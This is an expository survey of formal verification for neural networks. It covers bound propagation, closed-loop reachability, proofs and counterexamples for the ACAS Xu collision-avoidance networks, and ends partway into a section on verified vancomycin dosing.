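# Why formal verification of learned components struggles with environment modelling, system boundaries and unseen data

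## What a proof about a learned component has to assume

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof covers every input in a stated set. The method is well established for conventional hardware and software, and Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among its industrial users. Researchers now also apply it to learned components, the parts of a system (usually neural networks) that acquired their behaviour from training on data.

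For many networks, a computer can find such a proof in seconds. The harder task is stating the proof's assumptions: which features of the surroundings matter, where the learned part stops and the rest of the system starts, and which future inputs and later versions of the system the conclusion covers. These decisions are easy for a sorting routine, but nobody knows how to make them completely for a network that processes camera images of a street.

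### A system, an environment and a property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020), first circulated in 2016, describes the usual procedure. A verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and a property, P (Φ in the paper), that the system should have. The precise mathematical statement of P is called the specification. The verifier checks whether S satisfies P in E and answers yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates P, and some tools attach a proof to a "yes".

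Suppose a program reads an integer x and returns x² + 1, and the requirement P is that the result is positive. In ordinary arithmetic, P holds because a square is never negative, so the result is at least 1. But on a machine that stores integers in 32 bits, the largest number is 2,147,483,647, and anything larger wraps round to the negative end. For x = 50,000 the program returns −1,794,967,295, which violates P. The engineer can either rewrite the program or change the assumption E to require that callers pass only values between −46,340 and 46,340. P holds again under that assumption, but the proof does not cover a caller who passes 50,000.

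So even this proof depends on an environment model, but the assumption is one line long, and a programmer can check it at every place that calls the function. Wing writes the general form as E, M ⊨ P, which means that system M satisfies property P given environment E.

### What a network verifier computes

A neural network is also a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a network as a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies an activation function. The most common activation function in verification work is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training chooses the weights, and reading them seldom shows what the network does. Bollig gives a three-neuron network that computes the larger of two numbers, then a network of the same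 shape with different weights. The second returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 92.79 for (4, 93), and it is hard to tell from its weights what function it computes.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the verification task as deciding whether ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in X, where f is a network, X is a set of admissible inputs and ψ is an output property. In practice, the verifier searches for an x in X that breaks the property, and showing that none exists proves that the property holds.

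A network with two ReLU neurons is small enough to do by hand. Let both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The fastest method pushes intervals through the network layer by layer. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight, and the upper bound uses the reverse. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore lie between −2 and 2. The ReLUs cut off the negative halves, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and their sum y lies between 0 and 4.

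The output y never exceeds 2. The neurons h₁ and h₂ cannot both reach 2, because h₁ does so only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ only when x₂ is −1. The interval method treats the two neurons as independent, so its range of 0 to 4 is an over-approximation, which contains every value the network can produce and some that it cannot. (Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the same sums without the ReLUs, where the true range is −2 to 2 and the intervals give −4 to 4.)

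| Claim, for all inputs between −1 and 1 | Is it true? | What follows from 0 ≤ y ≤ 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y ≤ 5 | Yes | Proved |
| y ≤ 3 | Yes | Unknown |
| y ≤ 1 | No: y = 2 at (1, 0) | Unknown |

A verifier that works this way is sound, meaning it never reports that a property is true when it is false of the model it analysed. It is also incomplete, meaning it can return "unknown" whether the property is true or false.

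Splitting the input set can tighten the bound, at the expense of more computation. If we split it at x₂ = 0 and repeat the arithmetic on each half, we get y ≤ 3 on both, which proves the middle claim. Splitting the range of x₂ into four equal pieces lowers the bound to 2.5. Splitting on the neurons instead gives an exact answer. Each ReLU is either on (its sum is positive) or off, so there are four cases, and in each the network is a linear formula. With both on, y = 2x₁; with one on, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂; with both off, y = 0. None of these exceeds 2.

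Verifiers that combine bounds with splitting are called complete, because given enough time they always reach an answer. But two neurons gave four cases, and 300 neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good bounds eliminate most cases without examining them, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), state-of-the-art verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks, but keep soundness.

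### How large a network can be

Size is therefore a separate difficulty from the question of what to assume, and there has been steady progress on it. Developers of verifiers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 benchmarks. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and settled 3,108.

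The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 queries on a family of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each; some of the original attempts had run for days. It also settled all 18 queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Yet it settled only 123 of 200 queries on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, which contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result calls for some caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most inputs with counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT also lost points for ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. On networks trained specifically to be easy to certify,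 the best tool settled 38 of 60 deliberately difficult queries.

A full proof of this kind remains out of reach for large language models. One reason, given in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), is that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Verification over a structured set of inputs, such as all texts that fit a given grammar, is more promising. *BEAVER* (2025) describes sound verification of language models as "generally considered infeasible due to model scale" and sets a narrower target. Its method resolves every sequence whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance, and it was tested on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

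Faster computers and better algorithms will presumably continue to extend these limits, but they won't remove the need for assumptions. The two-neuron network above is small enough to understand completely, and the proof that y ≤ 3 is correct. But the proof holds only for inputs between −1 and 1, and at (2, 0) the output is 4, which exceeds the bound.

### One run of the network, or many

The claim y ≤ 3 is an open-loop property, meaning that it relates a set of inputs to the outputs of a single run of the network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) defines the task as showing that no permitted input leads to an output in some unsafe set. The environment model in such a proof is only the set of permitted inputs. It leaves out where those inputs come from and what happens after the network produces its output.

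When a network steers a machine, its output affects its later inputs. A closed-loop property is a statement about how the network and machine behave together over time, for example that an aircraft never comes within a certain distance of another. To prove one, the verifier needs a model of the machine as well as the network, and it computes the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from given starting states.

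*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) shows how this works for a machine whose state x changes according to ẋ = f(x, u, w), where u is the network's command and w is a disturbance, such as wind, from a known set. The network issues a command at the start of each control cycle and holds it until the next. The verifier begins with the set of starting states and computes all commands the network could issue in them. It joins the set of commands to the set of states, then uses the equation to compute the states the machine could reach by the end of the cycle. These become the starting set for the next cycle. Nobody can compute the exact set for nonlinear equations in general, so the verifier computes an over-approximation.

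The looseness can compound from one cycle to the next. Suppose a controller is meant to bring a deviation x back to zero. In each cycle it outputs u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is simply x, and the machine moves to x − u/2. The deviation halves every time, so from a start between −1 and 1 it falls below 0.001 in ten cycles. Interval bounds don't keep track of how u depends on x. They put u anywhere between −1 and 1, and the next deviation anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten cycles the bound has grown to about 58, even though the system is stable. This is why closed-loop tools need richer descriptions of sets than intervals.

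A better description of sets would repair the proof, but the proof would still rest on the rule x − u/2, which describes the machine rather than the network. If the machine reacts five times as strongly as modelled, the deviation changes sign and grows by half in every cycle, even though the network and all its open-loop properties are unchanged.

In 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control* noted that much recent work had analysed networks in isolation, and listed realistic perception through cameras and lidar (laser range sensors) among the open problems for networks in feedback loops. Engineers routinely measure how strongly a machine reacts to a command, but they have no routine way to describe everything a camera might see.

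### The device driver and the car

Seshia and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a car with a device driver, the software an operating system uses to control a disk or a printer. Device drivers are one of the traditional successes of formal verification. A driver has a well-defined interface with its environment, which can influence it only through requests from the operating system and signals from the device. An engineer can model that environment by describing which requests and signals may arrive and in what order, without knowing why they arrive.

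Their contrasting example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera films the road, a neural network detects and classifies objects in the picture, and a controller applies the brakes when the car gets too close to one of them. The car is required to keep a safe distance from every other road user and object. E would have to cover the positions and speeds of other vehicles, pedestrians, wet asphalt, low sun, a dirty lens and a mattress that has fallen off a truck, and nobody can show that the list is complete. Seshia and colleagues call this the problem of unknown variables. Even when designers know which road users are present, they have little information about how these will behave, and modelling a sensor such as lidar is itself a major technical problem.

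Seshia and colleagues point out that engineers often use machine learning precisely because the environment is too complex and uncertain to write down. E is therefore likely to be hard to state wherever people most want learned components, not only in driving.

Verifiers of conventional software routinely make E broad enough to allow anything that might happen, and perhaps more. This is over-approximation again, applied to the environment rather than to the network, and it keeps the proof sound. It usually works for a device driver, because the software can be correct under any permitted sequence of requests. It tends to fail for a car, because if the model allows every nearby vehicle to swerve into the lane at any moment, no controller can avoid every crash, and the verifier produces many counterexamples that would never occur on a road. Seshia and colleagues describe this as the problem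 of choosing the right fidelity.

This problem is harder to fix than the loose bounds on the two-neuron network. The verifier could tighten those bounds by splitting cases because it had the exact weights, but no one has the exact function that describes other drivers. Probabilities help in part, since a model can treat a sudden swerve as possible but rare. But the probabilities are estimated from data, and Seshia and colleagues argue that the model must represent the uncertainty in those estimates. An analysis that treats them as exact makes a further assumption.

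People make the environment even harder to model, both those outside the car and, in a semi-autonomous vehicle, the driver who shares control of it. Researchers have modelled people as processes that may do anything within limits, as random processes, or with models learned from recorded behaviour. If the model of a person is learned, the proof about one learned component depends on a second one, which in turn depends on the quality of the recordings and on which features its designers chose to include.

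### Where the component ends

So far the boundary between the network and its surroundings has been easy to draw, and the open question was what to assume about the surroundings. But the choice of boundary also affects what the network should do.

To prove the braking system's classifier correct in the traditional sense, someone would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Bollig makes the same point about a classifier that distinguishes dogs from cats, and adds that if we had such a definition, we would probably not need the network. People can, however, define partial properties such as robustness, which means that a small change to the picture should not change the answer.

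Even the meaning of robustness depends on the task. Wing gives the example of a network that recognises cars. On the road, it should recognise a car with a dent in its side as readily as one without, but on a car factory's quality-control line it should not ignore the dent. The same network could therefore need opposite specifications in the two settings. Seshia and colleagues conclude more generally that for many learned components the specification comes only from the context, so a verifier has to model the surrounding system to state anything meaningful about the component.

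Engineers normally verify a large system by dividing it into parts, proving that each part guarantees something provided its surroundings meet certain assumptions, and then combining the results. This method requires a specification for every part. A perception network may not have one, which undermines the method and leads some researchers to place requirements on the whole system instead.

### Data nobody has seen

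To verify a trained model, Wing proposes replacing E, M ⊨ P with D, M ⊨ P, where M is now the trained model and D is data. D consists of the available data, which developers used to train and test the model, and the unseen data, which the model will have to handle in use. The purpose of training is to do well on unseen data, so a proof that covers only the available data does not show that the model serves its purpose.

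Traditional proofs avoid the issue because they cover every input. The program at the start of this section had to return a positive number for all integers or, if that requirement was too strong, for all integers in a stated range. Images have no such convenient range. The braking network takes pictures of 1,000 × 600 pixels with three colour values each, so Seshia and colleagues put the number of possible pictures at 256 to the power 1,800,000, which has more than four million digits. Almost all of these pictures look like random static. No one can state the right answer for static, but this doesn't matter because the camera will not produce it.

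Wing argues that the "for all" in a proof should cover a class of data distributions, meaning descriptions of how often each kind of input occurs. The class should not include all distributions, since a model is only meant to work for those that arise in the real world. A few parameters, such as a mean and a variance, are enough to specify the distribution for a simple statistical process, but large real datasets often fit no standard distribution or need thousands of parameters. In Wing's hiring example, a tool that selects job applicants learns from one population and should treat future populations fairly, so its developers would need to define formally which future populations count as similar.

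Most work on image classifiers proves the more modest property of local robustness. The verifier starts from one available picture and shows that no change below a certain size alters the network's decision. The input set is then a small box around a known point, much like the box around zero in the two-neuron example, and the verifier can handle it exactly. The box contains only that picture and slight variations of it. Wing would like to see proofs for changes that mean something in the task, such as rotating or darkening the picture, and for unseen data. Proofs for unseen data raise the question of how anyone could trust a description of data that nobody has yet collected.

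The model M can also change. In most traditional verification, S is a known program or circuit. Some learning systems, such as robots that learn by trial and error while they work, keep adjusting their weights after the proof is finished. According to Seshia and colleagues, designers must either account for future changes in the initial proof or repeat the verification as the system evolves. Changing a single weight can invalidate a proof. If the weight of x₂ in the second neuron above moves from −1 to 1, the two neurons become identical and y can reach 4, so the proved claim that y never exceeds 3 no longer holds.

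## Aircraft collision avoidance: networks that pass their checks and still collide

A set of small networks that tell an aircraft when to turn is a standard test case for the difference between one run of a network and many runs in a row. The networks come from research on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, count them among the most popular benchmarks for network verifiers. In principle this should be an easy case, because the inputs are a handful of numbers rather than camera images, the equations of flight are well known, and the requirement that two aircraft must not collide can be written in one line.

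### A rule table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which its designers intend as the successor to TCAS, the equipment that large commercial aircraft must carry today. The designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the available actions and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. The model penalises near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer uses it to calculate a score for every action in every situation and stores the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up its current situation and takes the action with the best score.

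The table is too large for the hardware. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw scores fill hundreds of gigabytes, and that a version thinned by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 GB. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage to less than 3 MB.

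The system takes seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the heading of the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship)
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time. Each network receives the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and returns a score for each of the five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score: a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. It repeats this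 every second.

These networks are an early research prototype, not the fielded system. When the verification work began in 2017, the developers of ACAS Xu had concentrated on the lookup table. The full specifications of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa (the version for large manned aircraft) also cover far more situations than the open-source models that researchers now use in their place. A collision in the analyses below is therefore a defect in the compressed prototype under the assumptions of the analysis, and is not evidence that an aircraft in service would collide.

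### What the 2017 proofs covered

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, were the first to prove properties of the 45 networks. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily be inconsistent during the search. In one example, Reluplex looks for an input between 0 and 1 for which a tiny network returns at least 0.5. It sets the network's output to 0.5, raises one ReLU's output to match, raises that ReLU's input to remove the inconsistency, and finally adjusts the network's input. All constraints now hold, without splitting any ReLU into separate on and off cases. Reluplex splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the 300 neurons often settled all the others.

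The team checked ten properties. One was that the network advises a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left; another was that it advises clear of conflict if the intruder is far enough away. Six held on every network the team tested them on. A seventh held on 41 networks and timed out on four, and an eighth timed out on the only network it concerned. The remaining two produced counterexamples. One counterexample confirmed a discrepancy, also seen in simulations, between a network and the table, and the team planned to remove it by retraining. The other property required that clear of conflict never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the specification was what needed correcting, because the team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable given the networks' strong bias towards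 repeating their previous advisory.

The third property sounds closest to collision avoidance. If the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, "clear of conflict" must not have the best score, so the system must order a turn. The formal version applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The team proved the property for all 42 networks they tried, in less than eight hours in total.

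At those speeds the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second and meet in less than one second. A strong turn moves the ownship about 20 feet sideways in that time. The studies in this section aim to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Whether the ownship escapes therefore depends on advisories from many seconds earlier, when the intruder was outside the range that the property covers. A network that advised "clear of conflict" at every distance beyond 1,800 feet could satisfy the property and still never turn the aircraft in time. The property also doesn't require a turn in the right direction.

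Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved collision avoidance, which they named as a possible next step. Two members of the team later described such properties as "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019). The same ten properties still make up the benchmark in the yearly verifier competition. Ladner and colleagues check the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The fast results of modern verifiers on this benchmark therefore all concern open-loop properties.

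### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove the closed-loop property itself, which is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, starting from any encounter in which the intruder is still out of range. Their assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. They also check for collisions only once per second.

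A proof of safety under such ideal assumptions would be weak, since a real system has to cope with noisy sensors, slow pilots and intruders that turn. But the same assumptions make a counterexample stronger, because neither sensor noise nor the pilot can have caused the collision.

The method has two parts. In the first, Bak and Tran round the state of the encounter to a grid before each run of a network, initially with steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. The networks can then receive only finitely many inputs, and running a network once shows what it does throughout a grid cell. Because this doesn't require reasoning about the network's layers, the method works for networks of any size or type and avoids the rounding errors inside verifiers that a later section discusses.

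The second ingredient is to search backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into groups by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are at a constant altitude difference. The first grid gives 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. The turn rate is constant within that second, so the equations of motion give this set exactly, without over-approximation.
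3. Run the networks on every grid cell in the set. Keep the cells in which they would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from the cells that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in this group of collisions. If the search reaches a state in which the intruder is more than 60,760 feet away (ten nautical miles, the limit of the system's range), it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

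Such a path belongs to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay the encounter from its starting point with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real, meaning that the original networks produce it under the assumed dynamics. Otherwise, they halve the grid steps and search again. They prove that this process must eventually end, either with a real counterexample or with a proof that the rounded system is safe.

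It usually took less than a minute to find a real counterexample. They describe four in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance (ft) | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow |
| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The system steered the ownship into the intruder's path |
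| 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 | The system kept ordering right turns until the end |
| 111 | 390 | under 500 | The system switched from a weak left to a strong right turn seconds before the collision |

In the second and most troubling case, the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship is already moving clear of its path. The starting values that Bak and Tran give imply that the aircraft would have missed each other by more than 4,000 feet if both had flown straight. The system orders a right turn anyway and keeps the ownship turning for almost a minute, until the two aircraft are 254 feet apart.

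The other cases seem to need different repairs. A longer range might prevent the first collision, though this would probably mean retraining the networks. In the fourth, the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees just as the advisory flips. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. If they are right, the fault lies at the boundary of the learned component, in the choice of how to represent direction as a number.

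Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with only ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. When they lowered the range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and refining the grid led to the real counterexample at 964.1 feet per second, in which the aircraft came only 1.5 feet inside the limit.

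The successful proof does not carry over to the original networks, which may give different advisories between grid points. An engineer could close this gap by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the proof applies to the system in flight. Bak and Tran expect that this would usually reduce performance slightly.

### What random simulation finds

Before this work, developers had evaluated the networks by simulating 1.5 million encounters, drawn from a statistical model of real manoeuvres with sensor noise. About one in every 10,000 encounters involved a near mid-air collision. This rate doesn't show whether the noise or the networks caused the collisions.

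To compare simulation with their own method, Bak and Tran removed the noise and drew the starting states uniformly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 for aircraft whose altitude difference was shrinking. Batches averaged 17.07 collisions in the first group and 0.07 in the second, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. Collisions were rarer in the second group because a random start must also bring the aircraft to the same altitude at the right moment.

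Simulation revealed that the system is unsafe, at least for level flight, but it was much worse at finding how fast an ownship could fly and still collide. In 150 million simulated level encounters, no colliding ownship flew faster than 452.3 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 881.6. When altitude could change, the fastest colliding ownship flew at 343.0 feet per second in simulation and 964.1 in the search. Someone who relied on the simulations might have concluded that an ownship flying at 600 feet per second was safe.

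However, a counterexample does not show how often its conditions arise. In the tail chase above, one aircraft flies at about 68 knots and the other at about 650, and Bak and Tran do not estimate how common such encounters are. A system could prevent many more collisions than it causes and still fail their test. Verification cannot settle whether that is acceptable, because it takes the requirement as given.

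### Simpler systems that pass

Julian and Kochenderfer had already obtained closed-loop proofs in 2019 for two systems, which they built and published because parts of ACAS X were not public. HorizontalCAS orders turns, and VerticalCAS orders climbs and descents. Both are based on early versions of ACAS X but are simpler. The horizontal networks have half as many neurons per layer as the ACAS Xu prototype, and both aircraft fly at fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder.

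They search forwards, dividing the space of encounters into small cells and using an existing network verifier to find every advisory that could occur somewhere in each cell. Assuming that any of these advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, they then compute every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. For the horizontal system this took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. Each step over-approximates the set of reachable cells, so if the computed set contains no collision, neither does the true one. In both systems the set eventually stopped changing, so the guarantee holds for all later time.

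The proofs assume aircraft that manoeuvre much less than those for which Julian and Kochenderfer designed the tables. The HorizontalCAS table allows for an intruder that turns at up to one degree per second in either direction, but the basic proof assumes that the intruder flies straight. They explain that the table balances the probability of a collision against the penalty for an alert, so it can accept a small risk. A proof must exclude every collision that the model permits, however improbable, and would probably fail with the original bounds.

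Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed the bounds to see where the proofs failed. In VerticalCAS, an order to climb produces an acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared, and the basic proof guarantees 390 feet of vertical separation when the aircraft meet horizontally. If the accelerations may deviate by 5 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation shrinks to 101 feet, just above the minimum of 100. At a deviation of 6, it falls to 12 feet and the proof fails. HorizontalCAS lost its guarantee when they slightly relaxed the bounds on turn rates. They had to retrain its networks to alert more readily, and could then allow deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

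If a pilot may take three seconds to respond, VerticalCAS can reverse its advice repeatedly while the pilot is still following earlier advice. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a rule, outside the networks, that forbids a second reversal. With errors of up to 5% in the intruder's measured position, they could not verify HorizontalCAS, and the network analysis took about a hundred times as long.

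These failed proofs are weaker evidence than Bak and Tran's counterexamples. The over-approximation alone may cause a computed set to include a collision, and Julian and Kochenderfer say that they cannot show the real system to be unsafe.

To test whether the simpler networks explain the difference between the two studies, Bak and Tran ran their backward search on the larger ACAS Xu networks with the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds. The prototype allows collisions within its full range of speeds, but it passes, at least in rounded form, when the environment model contains only one pair of speeds.

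### A proof with no time limit

Julian and Kochenderfer could extend their guarantee to all later time because the reachable set converged. Closed-loop tools more often analyse the system only for a fixed period. This doesn't suit systems like cruise control, which must be safe on a trip of any length. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid the problem by leaving the network out of the argument for long-term safety.

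Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. An engineer uses it to write a control envelope, which specifies the actions a safe controller may take in each state. The engineer then uses a proof assistant to prove that any controller that stays within the envelope keeps the system safe forever. The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true through every control cycle and rules out a collision. The engineer then only has to check that the network chooses an action the envelope allows in every state that satisfies the invariant.

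Teuber and colleagues' running example is a car following another that drives at a constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the speed at which it closes, and B = 100 the strongest braking, with a new decision every 0.1 seconds. The invariant requires a positive gap and 2Bp ≥ v², so the gap must be at least the braking distance v²/2B. Suppose p = 5 and v = 25. The braking distance is 625/200, or about 3.1, and the invariant holds. But if the car coasts for one cycle, the gap shrinks to 2.5, and full braking can no longer prevent a crash. The envelope therefore rules out coasting. One of their trained networks made a wrong decision in this region, and the simulated car crashed. After two further rounds of training on the regions with counterexamples, they could prove the network safe except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over.

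The question about the network is an open-loop property, like the ten properties of Katz and colleagues. Katz and colleagues chose conditions that a sensible network should satisfy, whereas Teuber and colleagues derive theirs from a proof about the motion, so satisfying it is enough to guarantee safety. The resulting query is more complicated because the condition contains squares, which standard network verifiers cannot handle. The method therefore approximates the squares with straight lines and then checks each possible counterexample against the exact formula.

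Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks for vertical advisories, each with six layers of 45 neurons, in scenarios where the intruder flies level. They took the envelope from earlier work on ACAS X and, like that work, left out clear-of-conflict advisories. Each previous advisory has its own network. Of the eight networks they examined, only the two that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. For each of the other six, the method listed every region of unsafe inputs, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

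This does not contradict the 2019 proof for VerticalCAS, because the two studies used networks of different sizes and started from different sets of states. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only states that an encounter can reach when the aircraft follows the networks' advice, while Teuber and colleagues considered every state that satisfies the invariant, whether or not that advice could lead there. Teuber and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the intruder flying level. When they allowed it to climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

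### Copying the table exactly

A more modest goal is to show that the networks reproduce the table. Christensen and colleagues use the open-source horizontal and vertical systems, run each network on every point of the table's grid, and store the points where it gives the wrong advisory in a small correction table. In flight, the system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In their best designs, the networks are right on at least 97% of the points. The combined system always agrees with the original table on the grid, and for the horizontal system it takes up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

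This shows whether compression has changed the advice at the grid points, but not between them. An earlier version of the method covered the regions between grid points, but only for aircraft flying at fixed speeds with no vertical separation. Scale is another obstacle, because the full ACAS Xa and Xu specifications have up to 10,000 times as many states as these open-source tables.

A network that copied the table perfectly would also have any faults in the table. Teuber and colleagues point out that previous work had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe before anyone replaced it with a network.

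### Closed-loop verifiers since 2025

General-purpose tools for closed-loop verification have improved quickly. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that joins the network and the equations of motion into a single graph, with a copy of both for each time step. It applies the bounding and splitting methods of open-loop verifiers to this graph. Because the bounds can account for how each command depends on the state that produced it, CLIPPER can avoid much of the growth that made interval bounds useless for the stable controller in the previous section.

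Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from a 2025 competition, including cruise control, an aircraft and a quadrotor. Four of the twelve specifications were false. CLIPPER proved six of the remaining eight, and the next best tool, CORA, proved five. CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds on one problem, while two older tools took 562 and 984 seconds. CORA was faster on three others, in which the system rotates as it moves and CLIPPER's box-shaped sets fit poorly.

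The two specifications that no tool could prove concern a docking spacecraft and the quadrotor, whose state has twelve variables. All the proofs cover 20 to 50 time steps and approximate continuous motion in discrete steps. None of the problems involves switching between dozens of networks, as the ACAS Xu prototype does. The controllers also receive positions, angles and speeds directly, so the proofs need no model of what a camera would show.

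## Drug dosing: a proof whose environment fits in a few equations

The aircraft proofs weakened when the other aircraft could turn or climb. A drug in the bloodstream behaves more regularly, because it enters, spreads and leaves at rates that a few constants can describe. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses such a description to prove that a neural network's doses never raise a patient's concentration of the antibiotic vancomycin above a chosen limit, however long the treatment lasts.

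Doctors give vancomycin for severe bacterial infections. Too little lets the infection continue, and too much can injure the kidneys. Sirman and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which 31.7% of patients had kidney injury.

Every 12 hours, the network receives five numbers (the concentration of the drug in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and returns the size of the dose. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Sirman and colleagues trained it on 50 simulated patients, each dosed by a hand-written rule for 24 simulated days. They wanted to show that a network can meet the conditions of the proof, and did not evaluate how well this one treats infections.

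### The body as a single tank

The environment model comes from pharmacokinetics, the study of how drugs move through the body. It is called the one-compartment model because it treats the body as one well-mixed volume. If a patient swallows a dose D at time zero, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Three constants describe the patient. The drug enters the blood at rate kₐ, the body removes it at rate kₑ, and the drug spreads through a volume V. The formula requires kₐ and kₑ to differ.

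At time zero both exponentials equal 1, so the concentration is zero. It rises to a single peak at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The height of the peak simplifies to (D/V)·e^(−kₑt*). D/V is the concentration that the whole dose would produce if it reached the blood at once, and the exponential, which is always below 1, accounts for drug that has not yet reached the blood or has already left it.

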